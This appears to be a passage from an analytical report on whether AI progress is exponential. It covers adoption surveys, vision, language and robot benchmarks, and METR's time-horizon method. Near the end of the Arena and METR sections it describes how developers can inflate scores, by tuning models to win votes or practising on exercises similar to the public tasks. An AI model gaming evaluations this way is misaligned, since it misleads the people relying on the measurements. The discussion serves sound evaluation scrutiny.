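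The Census Bureau also surveys a new sample of businesses every year. In late 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* cited a fall in the Census figures, steepest among large firms, to argue that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy". Willison's earlier chart shows use among large firms falling from about 14% to 12% in the summer of 2025. The Bureau had switched samples that July, so part of the fall may have come from asking different businesses. Large firms' use, measured with the broader question, then rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

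BCG's sample grew from 1,406 executives in 2024 to 2,360 in 2026, which could have distorted the trend. Technology companies plan to spend 2.1% of revenue on AI, compared with 0.8% for industrial and real estate companies, so a sample with a larger share of technology companies would show higher spending even if no company had changed its plans. But BCG reports that the companies' average revenue hardly changed and that planned spending rose in every industry, so the increase is probably real. The growth still wasn't steadily exponential, since spending rose by about a third in 2025 and then more than doubled.

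The best safeguard is to survey the same people twice. McKinsey did this with 552 respondents who took part in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, and their answers showed the same pattern as the full sample.

Another weakness of BCG's figure for 2026 is that it was a forecast. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organisations used AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported a year later that it had. Forecasts can also be too low. Lichtenberg reports that AI use in the Census survey is 2.3 percentage points above what businesses predicted six months earlier. Planned spending may therefore overstate or understate actual spending.

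### Why adoption slows down

The share of companies that use a technology often follows a logistic curve, even if the technology never improves. Suppose 1% of companies use some tool. Each year, every user recommends it to one company picked at random, no company gets two recommendations, and every company that hears of the tool adopts it. At first, almost every recommendation reaches a company without the tool, so the number of users nearly doubles each year. Later, most recommendations go to companies that already have it, so growth slows.

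| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using the tool | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

The tool was the same throughout, but a survey in the first four years would suggest exponential growth and one in the last two would suggest that progress had stalled. McKinsey's rise from 88% to 89% is what one would expect near the top of such a curve. Its measures with more room to grow kept rising. For example, the share of respondents whose organisations were rolling AI out across the whole business went from 38% to 44%.

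The Census figures also fit a logistic curve quite well. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to non-users doubles at a constant rate. Under the old question, this ratio rose from about 0.04 to 0.11 in two years, doubling roughly every 16 months. For the newer question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the share of users as 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, so the ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33, again doubling roughly every 16 months. The doubling time for the share of users lengthened from 17 months to 21. Four readings can't rule out other curves, and the true ceiling may be below 100%, but they are a good reason not to treat slower percentage growth in use as a sign that AI is improving more slowly.

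### From companies to capabilities

Fast adoption doesn't prove that AI capabilities are growing exponentially. Companies may adopt AI because it has become cheaper, comes with software they already use, or is used by their competitors. According to BCG, chief executives in the West are more likely than those in the East to say they invest in AI because they feel pressure or fear falling behind. Continued use is some evidence that AI is useful, since companies tend to drop tools that don't work. But once a tool is good enough, adoption can spread for years at a speed that has little to do with how fast the tool is improving.

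Flat profits also don't show that AI has stopped improving, because companies may need to reorganise before they gain much from it. The Next Web reports that McKinsey compares this to the arrival of electricity in factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the machines where they were. The larger gains came later, when small motors let them rearrange the machines to suit the work.

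Most people also use AI for only a small part of their work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI lets someone do three hours of work in those 1.5 hours, it saves under 4% of a 40-hour week. Even a perfect AI that did the same work instantly would save only 7.5%. To save more time, the person would have to use AI for other work.

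Productivity gains don't always become profits, either. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with the same tools, competition may force them to lower their prices, so that customers get most of the benefit. AI also costs money to run, and about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said these costs had limited their organisation's use of it.

McKinsey's flat profit figure therefore doesn't conflict with the four-month doubling time that the firm published a month later. Tinkoff and colleagues likewise write that adoption tends to move more slowly than the technology. But the profit figure is evidence against the claim that AI's benefits to business are already growing exponentially. If they were, more companies should notice them each year, and the share that did was the same in 2026 as in 2025.

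## How fast are vision, language and motion control improving on direct tests?

Benchmarks measure the technology itself, so they are more direct evidence of the pace of progress than company surveys. Many of the best scores appear in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* covers results up to early 2026, and newer tests extend the language and robot results to November. Each score below is the best that any system had reached by the date given, and the leading system often changes from one year to the next.

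### Vision

Vision tests used to consist mainly of labelling photographs. AI systems now match or beat people on ImageNet, the standard test of that kind, so researchers have moved to questions that combine seeing with reasoning. MMMU, for example, has college-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables. A system might have to answer a medical question from a diagram, or find the limits in a table and apply them to a word problem.

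| MMMU | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | February 2026 | Best human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 59.4% | 78.2% | 87.6% | 88.2% | 88.6% |
| Gain in points | – | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Error rate | 40.6% | 21.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.4% |

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reports the gain of 18.8 points in 2024. The gain in 2025 was about half as big, but the comparison is approximate because the newer scores come from the testing firm Vals AI and the older ones from the models' developers. Progress is slowing when measured in points, but the error rate fell by 46% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, which is close to steady exponential decline. That decline may not continue for long. The best human expert gets 11.4% of the questions wrong, so some of the remaining errors may be due to faulty or disputable questions.

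MMMU also tests knowledge, so a system can improve by learning more medicine without seeing any better. Reading a clock requires hardly any knowledge, and AI is much worse at it. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 analog clock designs. People read 90.1% of the valid clocks correctly, while the best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read 50.6%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes. The models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours, which suggests that they often confused the hands rather than slightly misjudging an angle.

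Training models on more clock images helps only a little. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images got better at reading familiar styles but still failed on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. The best score in an earlier study of 62 clock images was 22.6%, but that study used different clocks, so a growth rate can't be calculated from the two results.

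Published scores don't reliably show how fast AI is improving at understanding video. Video-MMMU tests whether a system can notice the details in educational videos, understand the ideas and apply them to new cases. It uses 300 videos, which last about eight minutes on average. The best score on its leaderboard was 65.8% in 2024 and 66.0% in 2025, compared with 74.4% for people. The small change mostly reflects which models people submitted. The leaderboard has no model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic newer than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, and the leader in 2025 was a small model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training).

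The same test also measures how much a system learns from a video. Human experts' scores rose by 33.1 points after they watched. GPT-4o gained 15.6 points, the most of any model listed, and about a third of the models scored lower after the video than before it.

A Google DeepMind study of video generators provides better evidence of progress. The researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, then checked whether the video it produced solved a visual problem, such as finding the edges of objects or a path through a maze. Across more than 18,000 videos, Veo 3 did better than its predecessor, Veo 2, on every task with a numerical score. Specialised programs were still better at most individual tasks. The study compared only two versions, which is too few to show whether the improvement is exponential.

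### Language

GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of very hard academic questions. GPQA has text-only, graduate-level science questions, each with several very similar answers to choose from. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,700 questions from dozens of subjects, some with images, and is designed to stay difficult for AI.

| Benchmark | Late 2023 | Around January 2025 | Late 2025 | November 2026 | Human experts |
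|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 87.7% | 93.0% | – | 81.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 8% | 38.3% | 74.2%, with tools | – |

The best score on GPQA rose 48.9 points in 2024, passing the human experts, but only 5.3 points in 2025. The fall in the error rate also slowed, from 80% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Scores had little room left to rise by then, so the slowdown is due more to the test's ceiling than to the models.

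Humanity's Last Exam still had plenty of room. The 8% comes from the paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues (2025), and the 74.2% from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The exam has no human score to compare these with, since nobody is an expert in all its subjects. Whether progress on it is speeding up depends on how one reads the three scores:

- The best score grew 4.8-fold in the first year and 1.9-fold in the second, so its growth rate fell.
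- It rose by 30 points and then by 36, so the gains in points grew slightly.
- The error rate fell by 33% and then by 58%, so errors disappeared faster.

The last figure may also overstate the trend, because some of the 36 points could come from tools that let a model look things up or run calculations, rather than from a better model.

When models approach the maximum score on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one. They replaced MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. The new test separated models much better at first. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. But by early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro all scored above 87%, within about four points of one another.

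The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since retired MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists as "legacy" evaluations. Humanity's Last Exam went from a best score of 8% to the legacy list in less than two years. Its replacement, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions. It may not last long either, since Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it in October 2026.

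This turnover makes long trends hard to see. Language models scored around 90% on one test and 8% on the next at about the same time because the second test was harder. A single benchmark usually covers only the few years between being too hard and too easy, and composite indices are meant to join those periods together.

Two reports can give different histories for the same benchmark. GAIA tests AI assistants on practical questions that may require browsing the web or reading files. Stanford HAI's 2025 report gave the best score for 2024 as 65.1%, but the chart in the next year's report rose from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% by September. The first report used GAIA's own leaderboard, and the second used a leaderboard run by Princeton University, which had tested different systems. The gain in 2025 was about 9 points or about 54, depending on which starting score is used.

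Some measures of language ability have no maximum score. On the website Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes give each model a rating on an Elo-like scale. The top rating rose from 1,322 in spring 2023 to 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, or about 47 points a year in the first period and 90 in the second. On this scale, a steady rise would mean exponential growth in the odds of winning against a given older model. By this measure, people would prefer the 2026 leader to the 2023 leader about 74% of the time.

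But Arena voters may prefer a longer or more pleasant answer to a more accurate one, and developers can tune models to win votes. Critics accused Meta of doing this with specialised versions of Llama 4, though the company disputed the claims about its testing.

The length of text that models can use has grown even faster. On two tests of long documents, one of following a story and one of finding scattered facts, the length at which the best models were 80% accurate grew about 250-fold in nine months, doubling roughly every five weeks. That pace couldn't continue for many years. Finding facts in a long text is also easier than understanding it. On LongBench v2, which tests deeper understanding, the best model scored 57.7%, only slightly above the 53.7% that human experts scored with a 15-minute time limit.

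### Walking and running

Robots have improved much faster at locomotion than at handling objects. In August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58 seconds. The winning time a year earlier was 21.5 seconds, according to *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026). The winner's average speed therefore rose about 2.5-fold in a year.

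The starting figure is uncertain. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) gives the best time at the first games as "over 12 seconds", which would make the increase in speed only about 40%. Either way, two races can't establish a growth rate, and physical limits would soon stop speed from growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the 2028 winner would run at about 260 km/h.

Robots have also run faster than people over longer distances. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that a robot made by the phone company Honor won Beijing's humanoid half-marathon in April 2026 with a time of 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds.

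A robot can run fast without full control of its body. Tiangong Ultra couldn't stop after its record sprint and crashed into a padded barrier, as did several rivals. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes robots collapsing one after another past the finish line, with some needing stretchers.

Training a robot to move also takes much less computing than it did. The best paper of 2026 at CoRL, a leading conference on robot learning, presented SuperMimic, a method for controlling a humanoid's whole body. 钟 and 周 (2026) report in *机器人顶会CoRL放榜，广工校友夺魁*, a Chinese article on the awards, that it needed three hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and beat a method that had used 128 GPUs for seven days, a drop from 21,504 GPU-hours to 3. The researchers tested SuperMimic on more than 129,000 clips of human movement and then on a real robot, a Unitree G1.

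### Handling objects

RLBench, a simulation, is one of the most widely used tests of robot arms. The full collection of tasks ranges from reaching for a target to opening an oven and putting a tray inside. Researchers usually report results on a standard set of 18 tasks, giving the system 100 demonstrations of each to learn from.

| RLBench | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
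| Best success rate | 20.1% | about 48% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 89.4% |

Progress was rapid until 2024 and then slowed sharply. Between 2022 and 2024, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points a year and the error rate nearly halved each year. In 2025, the success rate rose by 2.6 points and the error rate fell by only a fifth. Perhaps the last few tasks are much harder than the rest, or researchers have lost interest in a test that robots nearly pass. Stanford HAI's chart and the usual rankings don't include a human score, but most adults would find the tasks trivial.

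Longer chores are far harder. BEHAVIOR-1K consists of 1,000 household activities that people said in surveys they would like robots to do. Myers's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* explains that the organisers chose 50 of them, from making toast to tidying a room, for the first competition based on it, in 2025. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025) shows that the winning team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts and, with partial credit, achieved about 26% of the goals. Robot Learning Collective's *Winning BEHAVIOR 1K Challenge*, the winners' own account, reports that their system had almost solved some chores but failed others in all ten trials.

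The AI Index's summary reports this result as a 12% success rate on "real household tasks", but the robots and homes were simulated, and only the choice of chores came from real life. The next edition, Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), will be hard to compare with the first because it has 100 chores instead of 50 and ranks teams by a score that includes partial credit.

Results from autumn 2026 suggest a sudden acceleration. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time.

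| | August 2025 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed at least 80% of the time | 17% | 25% | 43% |

The share rose by 8 points in a year and then by 18 in three months. Playground also compares systems by their odds of outperforming one another. The leader's odds grew 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. Their doubling time therefore fell from over nine months to about one. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress for a year, and then the odds increased 21-fold.

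Playground attributes the jump to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general-purpose language models that now rank above all the software built specially for controlling robots. A doubling time of one month is a doubtful basis for a forecast, because a new kind of system has entered the rankings and the pace may drop once researchers have worked out what it can do. Playground offers to evaluate companies' models, so it benefits from interest in its index. Still, nine of the ten best systems in the ranking were less than three months old, so the jump was not due to a single lucky result.

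Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), another test from the same month, gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. None finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

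Playing the piano and loading a dishwasher require different hand skills. Piano keys stay in place and a press either works or doesn't, whereas a plate can slip, tip or catch on the rack. A shirt changes shape as soon as a robot touches it.

A third simulation, RoboColiseum, gives similar results for slightly older models. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four general models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised system called Paimon at tasks that involve handling objects, such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It succeeded after a hint to hold the handles.

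### From simulation to homes and factories

Tests on real robots are slower and more expensive, so there are fewer of them and hardly any yearly series. In a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, a two-armed robot called ALOHA hung up a shirt in 70–75% of attempts and tied a shoelace in 40–70%, depending on how neatly the researchers had laid them out. When stacking kitchen items, it succeeded 95% of the time with a bowl, 65% with a bowl and a cup, and 25% with a bowl, a cup and a fork. Each extra object gave it another chance to fail, so a robot can score high on short tasks and very low on whole chores.

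General-purpose models are also being used to control real robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked the model to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was strikingly good.

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) went further and let the same family of models direct a Unitree G1 robot in a new kitchen, without any training there. The model chose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and kept a memory of where things were. The robot gathered coffee bags, threw away old cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. This would have been remarkable a year earlier. But a demonstration doesn't show how often a robot succeeds, and bags and cartons are fairly easy to handle.

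Factories are easier for robots than homes because the parts arrive in the same place every time. Figure AI's humanoid Figure 02 did one job at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months, loading more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. Neither Figure 02 nor Amazon's Vulcan has a published series of yearly scores.

Candelon and Asséo estimate that robots will handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home within 10 to 15. Asséo invests in robotics, which is usually a reason to expect optimism, but even these estimates put home use much later than factory use. They are judgements based partly on visits to robot makers, not calculated from test scores.

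### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that the main difficulty with hands is a lack of training data. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train large language models. Nothing comparable exists for robots. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg explains why the obvious sources fall short:

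- Videos of people show what they did, but not the exact movements in three dimensions.
- Simulation works well for running and acrobatics, but has not worked for useful tasks with the hands.
- Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot like a puppet, produces good data very slowly. Eight hours of work gives eight hours of data.

If the 100,000 years are years of non-stop reading, they equal about 877 million hours. Ten thousand people who each steered a robot for 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years to produce that many hours. The comparison is rough because an hour of movement and an hour of reading contain different kinds of information. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because he considers their task more complex.

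Supporters of a data-driven approach reply that robots don't have to learn everything from scratch. A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. If it builds on a model already trained on text and pictures, it can recognize a mug and interpret "put it on the shelf", so it needs robot data only to learn the movements. The company Physical Intelligence has used such models to fold laundry on several types of robot without retraining them for each task. In early 2026, however, Stanford HAI still considered the technology at the research stage.

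Simulation could provide the movements. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, so eight hours of computing can yield far more than eight hours of data. SuperMimic's results support using simulation for whole-body movement. For hands, the simulator must also model friction, softness and slipping accurately, or the robot will learn movements that fail on real objects. Companies such as Nvidia are trying to solve this with models that learn physics from data and then generate new training scenes.

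Developers can also collect real data without robots. Xiaomi (2026) trained its robot model on 100,000 hours of object handling that people recorded this way in more than 1,700 settings. It then added data from real robots, including over 7,200 hours in people's homes. The model's errors in predicting movements fell steadily as the data and the model grew. The same pattern made larger language models successful, though a smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will handle objects more reliably.

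Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to about 11 years, roughly one nine-thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Closing that gap would take only about 13 doublings, which means 13 years if the data doubled every year, or a little over three if it doubled every three months. Money is available, since investors put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026, more than twice the previous full-year record. Companies are building "robot gyms" and giving people goggles and gloves to record their movements, according to a founder of Dexory cited in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Dexory sells data collected by its warehouse robots, so it has an interest in calling data scarce.

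Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then letting them collect data at work. Waymo's self-driving taxis already do this. They made about 150,000 paid trips a week in October 2024 and about 450,000 by late 2025, so their supply of data is growing quickly. Household robots can't do the same until people find them useful enough to buy.

General language models also challenge Goldberg's argument, because they learned to control robots with little or no robot data. In 2025, he did not expect robot butlers within even ten years, and the results in HomeBody's kitchen make that prediction look less certain. But his argument does predict the failures with dishes and laundry. These models seem to have learned from text and pictures where to go and what to do, but much less about how to hold things.

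### Can one growth rate describe all three?

Error rates allow a rough comparison between the three abilities. The table shows how much the best system's error rate fell over the latest period of about a year.

| Benchmark | Ability | Period | Error rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Language | Late 2025 to November 2026 | 61.7% to 25.8% (with tools) | 58% |
| GPQA Diamond | Language | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 12.3% to 7.0% | 43% |
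| MMMU | Vision | 2024 to 2025 | 21.8% to 12.4% | 43% |
| RLBench | Handling objects | January 2025 to January 2026 | 13.2% to 10.6% | 20% |

At these rates, errors would halve in about ten months on Humanity's Last Exam and in about three years on RLBench. Language is improving fastest and motion control slowest on the tests used here, but a different choice of tests would reverse the order. Playground's odds for robots doubled about every month in autumn 2026, while GPQA had hardly any room left for improvement. Sprinting speed may have more than doubled in a year, but it is measured in units that have no equivalent in vision or language.

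No single growth rate can therefore describe vision, language and motion control together, and most of them don't have a single rate individually. In early 2026, the best vision models nearly matched the best expert on university diagrams but misread half the clocks. Robots can run faster than Usain Bolt, but they can't load a washing machine. Any claim that AI improves by a certain percentage a year in these abilities needs to specify the tests, the dates and the unit, because changing any of them can change the answer several-fold.

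The three rates may become more closely linked. Until recently, separate systems led in language and robotics, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are now among the leaders in both. A better general model could therefore improve robots on the day of its release, at least in planning and navigation. Progress with robot hands may still depend on data that a language model can't get from text.

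## Is the length of the tasks AI can complete growing exponentially?

The main evidence comes from the time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), the nonprofit that developed the measure, calculates it for different success rates, usually 50% and 80%. On METR's software tasks, the best systems' 50% horizon rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in 2026. That rise fits an exponential curve well. The long-run doubling time is much more certain than the horizon of any one model, and neither necessarily applies to other kinds of work.

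### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a programmer up to 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour machine learning research projects.

| Example task | Time a person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
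| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

The measurement then goes as follows:

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human timing.
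2. AI agents (here, language models that can run commands and use tools) attempt the same tasks, about eight times each. Automatic checks decide whether each attempt passes.
3. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of task length.
4. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

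where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). A computer searches for the h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks count for less, so that four variants of one task together have the weight of two unrelated tasks.

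METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for the agents in the original study. It means that the odds of failure grow about 1.8-fold whenever task length doubles (β is about 0.87 in the formula above). An agent with that slope and a two-hour horizon would have these chances:

| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
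| Chance of success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. It always passed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

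### From two seconds to a working week

In the original study, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold rise, or between 11 and 12 doublings in about six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all the horizons and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They estimated the interval by repeating the calculation on 10,000 random redraws of the tasks and attempts.

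METR also tried a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which is superexponential and reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fitted much worse than the exponential. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the data show only that growth hadn't come near a ceiling, so they can't exclude a logistic curve with a high one.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks and measured 14 of the models again.

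| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, mainly because the tasks had changed. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than on the old ones, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. In both columns, growth is faster in the later periods, but determining whether the trend has accelerated requires separate statistical tests.

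The horizons of individual models are much less precise. The first five rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
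| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR needed longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time for task length is now about 3.6 months. Faisal's article gives no confidence interval for either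 figure, and most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

Small differences in doubling time soon become large differences in time horizon. The table starts from five hours, roughly the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Doubling time | Start | After 4 months | After 8 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 hours | 7 | 11 | 16 | 54 |
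| 4 months | 5 hours | 10 | 20 | 40 | 320 |
| 3.6 months | 5 hours | 11 | 23 | 50 | 508 |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the November 2026 result is close to what a four-month doubling time predicted and well above the 16 hours that a seven-month doubling time predicted. The match is rough because the tasks had changed, but it still counts against the idea that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was a brief spurt.

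Forecasters close to the data have guessed both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, a working week. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

### Too few long tasks

Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. The roughly 230 tasks range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, few remain to show where it starts to fail. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to be longer than eight hours. The upper end of its confidence interval, 66 hours, is therefore more than twice the length of the longest task.

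There are so few long tasks that a handful can change the result a lot. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public machine learning research projects. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

Developers could also train for this kind of test without seeing the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, and that most tasks of roughly that length were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning work. Anyone can read the descriptions and buy or generate similar exercises. METR's best reply is that about 85% of its tasks are private and that most models' horizons change by only 5–10% when the public ones are excluded. This is good evidence that models haven't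 memorised the answers, but weaker evidence that they haven't practised on similar problems, because such practice would help with private tasks too. It would make the models better at security puzzles, but their horizons would overstate their progress at other work.

The estimated horizons also depend on the shape of the curve. AI agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, but a steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting these failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Other reasonable curves cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. An earlier error had also made the curves too flat, and METR's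 correction in March 2026 shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

These problems affect the long-run trend much less. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the line on a logarithmic scale would be higher but have the same slope. An error in only the newest models' horizons changes the slope, but the change is smaller over a longer period. The horizon doubled 14.4 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and cutting the 12 hours to seven removes only 0.7 of those doublings, or 5%. Over the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the same cut lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 months to 4.2. The evidence for exponential growth since 2019 is therefore strong, but the pace over the past year is much less certain.

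### How long does a task really take?

The professionals METR hired were skilled but new to the code. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5–18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates fit task lengths based on the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. If the same range of ratios applied to all of METR's tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's work. METR therefore compares its tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do.

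The timings are also noisy. Barry's analysis for METR suggests that about 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks with the longest recorded times, just as the highest marks in an exam usually include some lucky guesses. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but Barry couldn't rule out a cut of 60% or none at all. A simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, cut recent horizons by only 10–15%.

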